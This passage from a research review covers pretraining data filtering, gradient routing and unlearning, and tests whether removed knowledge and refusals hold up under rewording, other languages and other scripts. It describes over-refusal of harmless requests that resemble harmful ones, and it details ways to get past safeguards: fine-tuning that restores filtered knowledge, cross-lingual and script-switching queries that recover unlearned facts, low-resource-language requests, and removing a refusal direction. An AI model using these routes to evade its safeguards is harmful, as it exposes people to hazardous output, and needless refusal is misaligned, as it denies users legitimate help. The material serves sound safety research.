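4. During pretraining, they either ignored the model's errors in predicting the flagged tokens, which they call loss masking, or also hid those tokens behind a placeholder, which they call removal.

Experiments with models of 521 million parameters used thresholds that filtered between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When token filtering and document filtering reduced medical knowledge by the same amount, token filtering consistently reduced knowledge of biology less.

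They then trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared the two approaches by compute slowdown. To calculate it, they measure how well a filtered model predicts medical text, find how much computing an unfiltered model needs to predict it equally well, and divide:

slowdown = computing spent on the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss.

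For the largest models, token removal caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. If each model were trained with 7,000 units of compute, the token-filtered model would predict medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1 unit. The document-filtered model would do about as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 233 units (7,000/30).

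The difference can also be expressed in model sizes. In this kind of training, a model twice as large also trains on twice as much text, so computing grows with the square of the size. The square root of 7,000 is about 84, and 1.8 billion divided by 84 is about 21 million. On medicine, the token-filtered model therefore performs roughly like an unfiltered model with 21 million parameters, and the document-filtered one like a model with about 330 million. Every model in the main series has more than 21 million parameters, so the exact figure of 7,000 probably depends on how far the trend can be extended.

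Filtering also lowered performance on other medical tests. Both the token-filtered and document-filtered models scored near chance on two medical entrance and licensing exams. In written answers to common health questions, the token-filtered models scored about a tenth as high for correctness as the unfiltered model, and one answer wrongly described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Document filtering did less damage to these answers. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on subjects less related to medicine.

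The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filter. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few samples the filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also treats as an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need more extensive filtering.

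### Refusing an unfamiliar subject

Rathi and Radford tested whether filtering out medical knowledge makes a model worse at refusing medical questions, since it might be worse at recognizing them. They trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. After token removal, a model refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. Loss masking led to slightly fewer refusals than no filtering. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

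Rathi and Radford suggest that the model only has to distinguish words it has trained on from words it has not. This would also explain why simple classifiers that read the filtered models' internal activity could separate medicine from everything else but struggled to separate neurology from infectious disease. A developer who filtered out both Q and a second hazardous subject could probably teach the model to refuse both, but not to follow a different policy for each.

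### Gradient routing: learning in weights that developers delete

All of these filters depend on labels, and good labels are scarce. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues note in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) that when the biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* is set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Rathi and Radford found that even a small rise in labeling errors makes a filter much less effective. Flagging more text can make up for this if the model is large enough, but the model then learns everything else somewhat less well.

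Gradient routing keeps the suspect text and controls where the model stores what it learns from it. In Shilov and colleagues' version, developers proceed as follows:

1. They reserve a small part of each layer for the target subject. In one experiment, this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units.
2. When a text carries the target label, they compute the usual update but apply it only to the reserved weights.
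3. When a text is confidently labeled harmless, they switch the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
4. When a text has no reliable label, they train all the weights as usual.
5. At the end, they set the reserved weights to zero.

The fourth step lets an unlabeled document about Q update any weight, which could weaken the scheme. In practice, once the labeled examples have made the reserved weights good at that subject, unlabeled text about it mostly updates those weights too. Researchers call this absorption.

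Shilov and colleagues measured how much unlabeled material gets past gradient routing. They trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish, leaving a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After the removal, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabeled material had leaked into the rest of the model. A filter with the same labels would have let the model learn from all of the unlabeled text. *Gradient Routing* (2024), which introduced the method, used even fewer labels, routing only 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. This damaged the model's predictions on a much wider range of hazardous biology text, and the damage persisted after some retraining on virology.

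Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of routing during pretraining in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They trained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters with a separate removable module for each of four subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp). A company could switch the virology module on for approved researchers and off for everyone else, without training a separate model for each group. When every text was correctly labeled, the method nearly matched data filtering.

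They then hid half the labels from a model with 800 million parameters. Their measure, roughly the inverse of the slowdown, is the fraction of ordinary training an unfiltered model needs to predict text on the removed subjects equally well. Filtering scored 0.85 and gradient routing 0.60. Routing's lower score is clearly better, but the model still knew a good deal of virology, about as much as an ordinary model does 60% of the way through training.

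Shilov and colleagues' routed model learned general knowledge roughly 5% more slowly than an ordinary one, and Roland and colleagues expect the added complexity of routing to deter some developers.

### How much retraining undoes a filter

Studies disagree widely about how durable filtering is. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medicine out of the training data and measured how many tokens of medical papers a model then had to train on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Their own method adds active suppression by taking one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents after every 50 steps of ordinary training on the filtered data. Shilov and colleagues ran a similar test with biology articles from Wikipedia. The table shows how many million tokens of target text the models needed to catch up.

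| Method | Biology, 254 million parameters (Shilov and colleagues) | Medicine, 1 billion parameters (Glarou and Jaggi) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 | 0.15 |
| Document filtering | 85–92 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | not tested | 0.23 |
| Gradient routing | 92 | not tested |
| Filtering with suppression | not tested | 2.09 |

By Glarou and Jaggi's measure, a document-filtered model catches up with an unfiltered one after about 100,000 tokens of training, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were still resistant to retraining after 300 million. Much of the gap must come from what each group counted as recovery. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and common vocabulary, but answering the WMDP questions requires particular facts. The attacks also differed, because Glarou and Jaggi chose whichever training settings recovered the loss with the fewest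 tokens. In Shilov and colleagues' test, a single training step used 260,000 tokens of biology, more than twice what Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model needed in total.

RMU's position also depends on the set-up, because Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model they had already filtered, so it is safest to compare results within a column. Suppression made the billion-parameter model about 20 times slower to catch up than filtering alone did, with little change in its general performance. The advantage was only threefold in a model a ninth of the size, so it may grow further in larger ones. Rathi and Radford's attack also shows why one measure should not be read as another. Their token-removal model had a 7,000-fold slowdown, but it needed 13 times as many tokens to recover as a model treated with RMU.

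To correct a mistake in a filter, a developer has to pretrain the main model again, or at least do a good deal more pretraining, whereas a classifier can be fixed by rewriting a policy and retraining a small model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes experiments on pretraining data as expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback. This may be one reason commercial filters can be less specific than research filters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and personal data before pretraining, and leaves filtering tailored to individual harms for future models.

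### Knowledge and propensities

Filtering has worked much less well against toxic language than against biology. Two research groups filtered toxic or otherwise harmful text out of pretraining and found that their models were sometimes easier to attack after safety training than unfiltered ones. When O'Brien and colleagues ran further attacks on one group's models, the filtered versions did not consistently resist retraining better than the unfiltered ones, and a few examples in the prompt could bring out the unwanted behavior.

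O'Brien and colleagues propose that the difference depends on whether the filter targets knowledge or a propensity. Knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, so a model that misses those documents has no other way to learn it. For example, a model is unlikely to infer that Q is made from A and B if it has never seen a document about Q. A propensity doesn't require precise knowledge. Even if insults are filtered out, the model will still have learned all the words in them from other text. This fits well with Rathi and Radford's account of refusals, since a model can recognize medical words as unfamiliar, while toxic sentences use mostly ordinary words that it has seen elsewhere. Some exposure may even help with propensities, because a model that has seen toxic text is better at recognizing it.

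The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly judges filtering to be more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviors. But the Singapore Consensus cites evidence that pretraining data greatly affects propensities as well as capabilities. Rathi and Radford also acknowledge earlier findings that models trained on less toxic text write less toxic text, and they expect filtering to help with some kinds of misaligned behavior.

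Much of this conflict arises because "works" can mean two things. Most of the favorable evidence on toxicity is about whether filtering can change how a model behaves by default, while the unfavorable evidence is about whether that change survives deliberate attempts to reverse it. For biology, filtering did well on both.

No one has tested this hypothesis directly. The toxicity studies used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, different filters and different attacks, so more than the kind of target varied. A fair comparison would filter the same data for a body of knowledge and for a propensity, then attack both models in the same way. Other methods that act during training may also work on propensities. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies routing to an 8-billion-parameter model during reinforcement learning, sending unwanted behavior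 into small, removable additions to the network.

### Skills with no documents of their own

Some abilities are mainly skills, rather than bodies of facts or propensities. Finding a flaw in software takes some knowledge of how flaws arise, but mostly it takes reading code closely and working out what it will do. A developer who removed every article about computer security from the training data would still want the model to learn to program, which requires the same skill.

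In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) calls "strikingly capable" at computer security. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and its security skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. A blog post, *claude mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), quotes the company as calling them "a downstream consequence" of general improvements in those areas. If so, a filter could not remove the data that taught the model these skills without also removing the data that made it useful to programmers.

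The essay *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) questions this account and suggests that the improvement came from deliberate reinforcement learning rather than from a larger or better pretraining run. If so, developers could leave out the source of the skill, but they would be removing exercises rather than documents. This is only a suspicion, whereas Anthropic knows what it trained the model on. Outsiders could settle the matter only by comparing training runs with and without such exercises.

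Roland and colleagues successfully isolated cybersecurity, but on a narrow test. They trained the module on security research papers and measured how well the model predicted more of them. A model could do badly on that test and still notice a mistake in a program. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists offensive hacking, which overlaps heavily with defensive work, among the abilities that filtering may be unable to limit. It also raises the question of whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that a filter has correctly judged harmless.

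Anthropic handles such a skill in one of its later models, Claude Fable 5, by using classifiers that detect security work and pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own evaluations of security tasks, Claude Mythos 5 was the most capable model the company had tested, while Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because of this routing.

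## Do removed facts stay removed in other words and other languages?

Asking for a fact differently is a simple way to check whether it is gone. If a method has removed the fact that Q is made from A and B, the model should fail on every question about Q's ingredients, in any wording and any language. If the method has only made the model less likely to answer one form of the question, the model should still answer other forms.

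A model may also fail on a translated question for reasons unrelated to unlearning. A model that writes poor Danish, for example, won't give the recipe in Danish even if no one has tried to remove it. Evaluators therefore need to know how well the model answered each form of the question before unlearning, and how well a model that had never learned the fact would do.

### Residual access

In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) built the Cross-Lingual Unlearning Tensor, a benchmark based on this principle. It covers 25 types of paraphrase and 174 pairs of a language and a script, so Chinese in simplified and in traditional characters counts twice. Most of the facts come from TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, and the model is meant to forget a tenth of those authors.

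The researchers used small models from three families, Tiny Aya, Qwen3 and Llama 3. They taught the facts to 27 copies of each model, each copy in a different language. They then unlearned the facts from each copy in that same language, using three methods separately: SimNPO, GradDiff (gradient ascent on the forget set plus ordinary training on the retain set) and RMU, which scrambles the model's internal activity. This produced 243 unlearned models. For each of the 81 taught copies, they also trained a reference model that had never seen the forget set.

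They call each combination of question language and answer language a route. On each route, they measure the probability that a model gives the right answer, and then calculate the residual access:

R = (p_U − p_O) / (p_FT − p_O).

Here p_FT is the probability after the model learned the facts, p_U is the probability after unlearning, and p_O is the probability in the reference. Suppose a model learned in English which prize an author won, and evaluators ask about it in Danish. With invented numbers, let the right answer have a probability of 0.60 before unlearning, 0.25 afterward and 0.10 in the reference. Then

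R = (0.25 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.30,

so 30% of the access that came from learning the fact is left, and unlearning has removed 70%. An R of 0 matches the reference. A negative R means that the model gives the right answer less often than one that never learned it.

A method can look thorough just because it ran for longer. Skow and colleagues therefore saved each model at short intervals and kept the first version that had lost at least 95% of its access in the language used for unlearning. The models from all three methods had then forgotten roughly the same amount in that language, so any difference in other languages came from how far the forgetting spread.

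The first three rows of the table give the average share of access removed on three kinds of route. The last two rows cover routes where both the question and the answer are in another language.

| Measure | SimNPO | GradDiff | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed, with question and answer in the unlearning language | 97.2% | 99.7% | 100.2% |
| Removed, with only the question in another language | 91.0% | 96.4% | 91.1% |
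| Removed, with question and answer in another language | 81.8% | 110.5% | 63.5% |
| Share of other languages with at least 90% removed | 30.0% | 71.1% | 18.0% |
| Access left in the worst language | 49.2% | 26.2% | 75.4% |

A team that tested only in the language used for unlearning would have passed all three. With RMU, on average more than a third of the access to the removed facts remained when both question and answer were in another language, and three-quarters remained in the worst language.

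GradDiff spread furthest, but its average of 110.5% means that it often pushed the right answer below the reference. It still left 26% of the access in the worst language, so it overshot in some languages and fell short in others.

The worst language was often a major one. Among 70 models unlearned with RMU, Russian was worst for 27 and English for 10. With SimNPO, no language stood out. Kannada was worst most often, but for only 5 models. These counts exclude languages in which a model never had much access to the facts, so poor language skill isn't counted as forgetting.

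### The same language in another script

Hindi speakers write in both Devanagari, the language's own script, and Latin letters. Skow and colleagues unlearned facts using questions in Latin letters, then asked the same questions in both scripts, always with the answers in Devanagari. In one example, the probability of the right answer fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001 when the question was in Latin letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when it was in Devanagari.

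The two questions have the same words in the same order, so a model that had lost the fact should have failed on both. The pattern held across 16 runs with two model families, two methods and both directions. Unlearning reduced the right answer's probability far more when the test used the same script as the unlearning, by a factor of about 420 for SimNPO and 3,900 for RMU. This is probably the study's clearest evidence that the methods blocked one form of the question and left the fact in place.

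In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) found that unlearning in romanized Hindi carried over to Hindi in Devanagari better than unlearning in English did. This seems to point the other way, but romanized Hindi differs from Devanagari Hindi only in script, while English differs in both script and language. They also found that unlearning in English affected romanized Hindi more than Hindi in Devanagari, with a similar pattern for Chinese. They conclude that models store part of a fact in a form that languages share and part in a form tied to the script.

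### Reworded questions

Changing the wording within one language has a smaller effect. Skow and colleagues compared pairs of English rewordings of the same question to see which one led the model to give the right answer a higher probability. After unlearning with SimNPO, rewordings that changed a modal verb did best in all three model families, winning 67.6% of their comparisons. But they had won 77.7% before unlearning, so they were easier to begin with, and only 28 questions had such a rewording. Two other types, which rearranged clauses or turned a question into a statement or request, each won about 4 percentage points more of their comparisons after unlearning than before, which suggests that unlearning suppressed these wordings slightly less than others.

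In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that rewording questions about removed facts hardly changed models' scores. They wrote three extra versions of every question and kept them out of training. After unlearning, the models scored between 3.7 points lower and 1.6 points higher on the new versions of questions about removed facts than on the originals.

One study ranked the wordings, and some wording always ranks first, even if all of them have become much worse at retrieving the removed facts. Shao and colleagues instead scored the answers that the models wrote, and their unlearning removed so much that a new wording could recover little. Rewording also lowered scores by up to 20.7 points on facts the models were supposed to keep, so some failures on reworded questions about removed facts may reflect the difficulty of the wording.

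### Paraphrases seen during learning

The wordings in which a model first learns a fact also affect how easily it unlearns the fact later. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, researchers fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, using either one description of each fact or three paraphrases. They then applied unlearning methods to some of the facts and tested the models with descriptions used in neither fine-tuning nor unlearning. They scored each method on how well it removed the chosen facts while keeping the others. A score of 0.5 means that the model lost both groups equally fast.

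Unlearning worked worse when only the facts to remove had appeared in three wordings during training, and better when only the facts to keep had. It also worked better when every fact had three wordings than when every fact had one, though the two effects might have been expected to cancel out. The researchers suggest that varied wording leads a model to store facts in a more organized way, so an algorithm can find and change one without disturbing the rest.

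A fact with three descriptions also appears in three training texts rather than one, so repetition may explain part of this. Krishnan and colleagues found that repeated facts are harder to remove. Repetition could also strengthen the facts meant to be kept, which would help them survive unlearning.

The same researchers then put several facts about a person into one paragraph, as on a web page. When they tried to unlearn one fact from each paragraph, the score was close to 0.5 in nearly every case. The score improved when they removed everything in a paragraph, or when each fact had its own sentence. These results suggest that the recipe for Q would be hard to remove, since it probably appears in many wordings and in the same passages as chemistry that the developers want to keep.

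### Choosing the languages to unlearn in

If a model can still recall a removed fact in other languages, the obvious remedy is to unlearn it in those languages too. Skow and colleagues tried this on nine models that had each learned the facts in six languages. A separate language model judged the answers in all six.

| Languages used for unlearning | Removed facts still given in full | Gibberish in answers about removed facts | Loss of probability on retained facts |
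|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% | 0.129 |
| Best set of three | 19.6% | 12.9% | 0.105 |
| All six | 13.7% | 16.9% | 0.130 |

Unlearning in all six languages removed the most, but it produced more than five times as many gibberish answers as unlearning in English alone. The loss on retained facts was almost the same as with English alone, so the figures only weakly support Skow and colleagues' claim that this approach does more damage to unrelated abilities. The harm is mostly in how the model responds to questions about removed facts, and most of it is already present with three languages. The stronger argument for using fewer languages may be that it avoids translating every deletion request into each language users might try.

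Their method for choosing a small set of languages, COVER, needs only harmless texts and the model as it was before unlearning:

1. The developers translate a set of harmless questions into every candidate language, run them through the model and record its internal activity.
2. For each pair of languages s and t, they measure how similar the activity on a question in s is to the activity on its translation in t. They subtract the similarity to the closest unrelated question in t. The average result is the margin M(s→t), which is high if the model represents the two languages' versions of a question alike.
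3. For a possible set S of languages to unlearn in, each remaining language t gets the margin from its best match in the set, c_t(S) = max M(s→t) over all s in S.
4. In the simple version, they choose the set with the highest average c_t. The full version also considers such things as the worst-covered language, with weights learned from 180 earlier unlearning results.

The third step discourages sets whose members all cover the same languages. If English and Spanish both have high margins for Russian and low ones for Arabic, each may be a good choice alone, but together they leave Arabic uncovered. Something like this may have happened with Llama. English, Spanish and Chinese worked best individually, but after unlearning in all three, the model still gave 32.4% of the removed facts in full. This was worse than the average of 28.5% for three arbitrary sets. COVER chose English, Arabic and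 Japanese, which lowered the figure to 25.7%.

On new deletion requests, COVER left 7.8–27.3% less residual access in the languages not used for unlearning than the average over all possible sets of three languages. Between 27% and 45% of the original access still remained. The reductions were much smaller on real news articles with human translations: 6.1% for Tiny Aya and 2.6% for Qwen when the test started from the beginning of an article.

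The learned weights added little. For Tiny Aya and Qwen, the full version chose the same languages as the simple one. For Llama, on one of two requests, reusing the best set from an earlier request reduced access about three times as much as COVER did. But the choice of languages does matter. In a group that included Hausa, Nepali and Swahili, the worst set of three left about twice as much access as the best.

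### Why other benchmarks disagree

Two other multilingual studies from 2026 reached very different conclusions about how far unlearning spreads. Each group taught a model facts in ten languages and then made it unlearn them in one. Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, conclude that unlearning mostly stays in that language. Shao and colleagues found that it spread so widely that no method could contain it.

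Farashah and colleagues removed two of TOFU's 200 authors, while Shao and colleagues removed half of the facts they had taught. With NPO, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell from 0.77 to 0.08 in the unlearning language and to 0.11 in the others. But the score in the other languages also fell, from 0.76 to 0.39, for similar facts that the model was supposed to keep. Accuracy on a general reading test dropped from 81% to 57%. Much of the drop in the other languages therefore came from damage to the model rather than from forgetting the chosen facts.

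Shao and colleagues call the forgetting incomplete because more of the removed facts survived in other languages than in the unlearning language. Their retrained reference suggests otherwise. It scored 0.21 on the removed facts without having learned them, so NPO had already gone too far. Putting their scores into the formula for residual access gives

R = (0.11 − 0.21) / (0.77 − 0.21) ≈ −0.18.

The six tested methods all scored below the reference on average, but individual language pairs could still score far above it. With one method, unlearning in Bengali left a score of 0.52 in English, while unlearning in English left 0.01 in Bengali.

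Another reason for the disagreement is the language in which a model learned the facts. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught models facts in one of five languages, made them unlearn the facts in any of the five, and tested them in all five. A Qwen model that had learned the facts in English scored 93 out of 100 in English but only 14 in Chinese. Unlearning in English lowered the Chinese score by 4 of those 14 points, so the small drop does not mean that almost nothing transferred.

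The transfer of unlearning between languages is easier to see in the language in which the model learned the facts, because scores there start high. A model that had learned the facts in Turkish scored 99 in Turkish and 11 in English. Unlearning in English still cut the Turkish score by 55 points, while unlearning in Chinese cut it by only 17. Xiang and colleagues found the most transfer between languages that share both a script and a family, such as English and German, and from languages with a lot of training data.

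They explain the Turkish result by suggesting that the model represents a question in much the same way in any language and puts it into a particular language only in its later layers. Unlearning changed mainly those later layers. Xiang and colleagues also recovered much of the targeted knowledge without retraining the model, which suggests that unlearning had suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it.

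Farashah and colleagues found that the amount of training data in a language did not explain their results well. Similarity in sentence structure was the best predictor of transfer, but the correlation was only 0.35–0.40, so it accounts for at most about 16% of the variation. That is too little to safely predict whether a removal in English would hold in Farsi.

Lizzo and Heck report the most pessimistic result. They tested TOFU in five languages, two of them also in Latin letters, and only their own method, which removes a set of directions from the weights, produced statistically significant forgetting in a language other than the one used for unlearning. However, they used a pass-or-fail threshold, so partial transfer counted as failure. Most of the other methods also failed when both unlearning and testing were in English, so their failures in other languages are weak evidence about whether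 forgetting carries over between languages. Unlearning in several languages at once did improve forgetting in a language left out, whichever one it was. Newer generations of two model families also did better, so results on older models may be too pessimistic.

In *μ²-Bench*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) taught and unlearned facts in four languages, then tested them in those four and four others. They tuned each unlearning method so that the model kept at least 90% of its score, in the training languages, on the facts it was meant to retain. LingTea, a method designed for multilingual models, came first in 69% of comparisons in the training languages and 86% in the others. But LingTea could still remove very little. When the researchers used it to try to remove facts about 5% of the people from a Gemma model, the model still answered questions about those people correctly at least 94%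 of the time in the training languages.

Shao and colleagues thus saw much forgetting and much damage, while Hwang and colleagues often saw little of either. An earlier paper from the second group, *Knowledge Beyond Language* (2026), treats all the language versions of a fact as one unit and measures how much of it persists between languages after NPO. The score was 0.05–0.18 for the smallest forget set and up to 0.44 for larger ones. A method that looks reliable for one person's data may therefore be much less reliable for a large body of chemistry knowledge.

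Scoring can also miss facts that remain after unlearning. In one of Hwang and colleagues' examples, a model had never been taught the fact in English but still correctly answered "wolves" to an English question. After unlearning, it replied in English but used the Spanish word, "lobos". A test that looked for matching words would have counted the fact as forgotten.

Unlearning affected stereotypes differently from facts. When Farashah and colleagues trained a model in English to answer "Unknown" instead of choosing a stereotype, it chose stereotypes less often in all ten languages. A stereotype is closer to a propensity than to a single fact, and the model may have learned a general habit of choosing "Unknown" that would transfer more easily to other languages. Farashah and colleagues caution that the amount of transfer is hard to judge because the model's bias already varied between languages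 before unlearning.

### Removals that should stay in one language

Shao and colleagues also tested requests to remove a fact in only one language. The model should stop giving the fact in French, for example, but still give it in the other nine languages. All six methods failed. The overlap score in the other languages should have stayed near 0.81, but it fell to 0.18 even with the best method.

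There is no retrained model to compare against for such a request. A model trained on the fact in nine languages would probably pick up some of it in the tenth, and a model trained without the fact in any language would not know it in any of them. Shao and colleagues therefore treat this as a test of control over the model's behavior rather than of removal. In this report's terms, it is suppression by design, and the unit it targets is closer to a request than to a fact.

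Developers may still be able to confine a change to one language. Lizzo and Heck separated the directions in a model's weights that languages share from those specific to one language. Removing the shared part harmed performance in all languages, while removing a language-specific part mainly affected that language. For Q, developers would want to remove the shared part, because users could get around a removal that holds in only one language by translating their question.

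### Edits and filters across languages

ROME's formula suggests that a knowledge edit affects other names only to the extent that their keys resemble the edited one. An edit to the English name of Q should therefore affect its Russian name only to the extent that the model computes similar keys for both. Even then, the model has to express the new answer in Russian.

Experiments on teaching facts provide indirect evidence on that last step. When Skow and colleagues taught models facts in one language, the probability of the right answer rose by 0.82 in that language. It rose by 0.47 if only the question was in another language, and by 0.09 if the answer was too. Farashah and colleagues report that Lu and Koehn found false information introduced in one language can spread to others. These studies used ordinary training, whereas ROME and AlphaEdit make a much narrower change, so their edits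 might transfer less well to other languages.

These results also matter for data filtering, because a filter that removed every English document about Q but missed the Danish ones would let the model learn the recipe in Danish. How much of the recipe it could then give in English depends on the model. Hwang and colleagues trained models on facts in four languages and tested them in four others. Their Gemma model answered correctly 77–80% of the time, and their Qwen model 24–43%. In Xiang and colleagues' experiments, a model that had learned facts in German scored 90 in German but 16 when both question and answer were in English. Letting it answer the English questions in German added 33 points.

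These models learned the facts through fine-tuning, but a filter acts on pretraining data, which may repeat a fact many more times and in more languages. The results are still a reason to search for documents about Q in every language the model will learn, and to test the filtered model with answers in those languages as well as in English.

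## Do refusals and classifiers hold in other words and other languages?

Refusal training and classifiers both learn from examples, and no set of examples can include every wording of a harmful request in every language. How well they work on new wordings and languages depends on what the model learned from the examples. It may have learned to recognize harmful requests in general, or it may have learned to recognize requests that resemble its examples, even in ways unrelated to harm, such as subject, phrasing or language. If it learned only the resemblance, it will refuse harmless requests that are similar to the examples and answer harmful requests that aren't.

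### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, studied mistaken refusals. They had a language model remove the harmful intent from requests in a safety training set but keep everything else. For example, a request about stealing documents from an office filing cabinet became a question about retrieving them legally. They call the harmless text that remains a refusal trigger.

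They then rewrote each trigger at three distances from the original. Level 1 rewrites keep every object and action and change only the wording. Level 2 rewrites may leave out one object or action, and level 3 rewrites may leave out several.

The researchers fine-tuned an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which rarely refused anything, by minimizing

L = α L_refuse + (1 − α) L_help.

L_refuse is the model's error on harmful requests, which it should refuse, and L_help is its error on harmless requests, which it should answer. If α is 1, the model trains only on refusals. The table shows how often the model refused the harmless requests.

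| Harmless request | Before training | α = 1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Level 1 | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Level 2 | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Level 3 | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

With α at 0.2, the model refused 71% of the triggers, though none of them asked for anything harmful. Changing only the wording made almost no difference, so the model had not just memorized strings. Refusals became much less common only when the objects and actions were removed. The model seems to have learned to refuse the subjects of its training examples as well as the harm in them. The results for α = 1 are less informative, because a model trained only on refusals refuses almost everything.

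Resemblance to harmful requests can't explain every mistaken refusal. When the harmless training examples were about 22,000 ordinary requests, the model also refused 96% of grade-school math problems, which look nothing like requests for help with crime. Xue and colleagues then replaced the ordinary requests with 248 based on the triggers, each with a helpful answer. Refusals of math problems fell to 1%, and refusals of general requests fell from 57% to 21%, still above the 5% measured before any safety training. But on one benchmark, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose from 1.4% to 8.0%.

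A few harmless examples that resembled the harmful ones therefore helped the models tell the two apart more than thousands of unrelated examples did, but also made the models somewhat less safe. The study used small, altered models and detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so its percentages may not apply to commercial systems. It also provides little evidence about harmful requests in unfamiliar wording, but other work has found that changing a request's grammatical form can weaken refusals.

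### A direction for harmfulness

Translation is a harder test than paraphrase because it changes nearly every word while keeping the meaning. If a model answers a harmful request in Khmer that it would refuse in English, it may have failed to detect the harm or detected it without refusing. The reply looks the same in both cases, so researchers have to examine the model's internal activity to tell them apart.

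Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, did this with a direction calculated from contrasting examples. Let h(x) be the model's activity at one layer, at the last token of a request x. They average h over harmful requests to get μ_H and over harmless requests to get μ_N. The direction v and the harmfulness score s are then

v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖, and s(x) = h(x) · v.

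Other researchers calculate a direction in the same way and call it the refusal direction. In English, the requests that are harmful and the requests that a well-trained model refuses are nearly the same, so a high score could mean either that the model has detected harm or that it is about to refuse. Testing languages in which the model often answers harmful requests helps to separate these explanations.

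### Recognizing harm without refusing

Aziz and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. They sorted the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Ten high-resource languages, including English, Polish and Japanese, each had more than 1%. Six low-resource languages each had less than 0.1%: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

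On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in the seven mid-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. They refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so they were not just producing confused replies to everything. The gap between high- and low-resource languages varied by model. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 94.5% to 70.3% for Gemma 2 and from 85.6% to 28.8% for Qwen 2.5.

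The researchers then calculated v from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in the other languages. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request outscored a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. This was true even in some languages where the model answered most harmful requests. Much of the information needed to tell harmful requests from harmless ones was therefore present when the model failed to refuse.

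The scores for harmful requests were lower in the low-resource languages, though. As an invented example, suppose a model refuses when the score exceeds 6. Harmful requests score about 10 in English and harmless ones about 2, while the same requests in Khmer score about 5 and 1. The model answers the harmful Khmer requests because they score below 6, even though a cutoff of 3 would separate them well from the harmless ones.

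To test whether the models use the information behind the score, Aziz and colleagues changed the models' activity directly. Removing v made the models answer most of the harmful requests that they had refused in high-resource languages. Adding v brought back many refusals in low-resource languages, which needed more of it than English and the other high-resource languages. The models still answered some requests, so low scores explain only part of the gap.

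Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, found related evidence by identifying connections between neurons in successive layers that matter for refusing harmful requests and that English shares with other languages. Disabling these shared connections in Qwen3 raised the rate of unsafe answers on one benchmark from 33% to 92%, while disabling as many random connections had no effect. In Llama 3.1, the rate rose from 31% to 53%. Puzzlingly, disabling the complete set that contains the shared connections raised Qwen3's rate to only 83%. The shared connections matter for refusal, but they may not simply carry it over from English to other languages.

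### What a calibrated gate can fix

If the scores have only shifted, developers should be able to correct for the shift without teaching the model a new concept. Aziz and colleagues built a small classifier, which they call a gate, to do this:

1. They calculate a separate harmfulness direction for each of the ten high-resource languages and train a classifier on a request's scores along a combination of them.
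2. They add 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language and use them to help set the classifier's cutoff.
3. If the classifier rates a request as harmful, they add v to the model's activity. If it rates the request as harmless, they remove v.

The table gives the average refusal rates in the six low-resource languages before and after they added the gate.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
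|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 28.8% → 62.7% | 13.5% → 20.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 70.3% → 90.8% | 10.1% → 11.3% |
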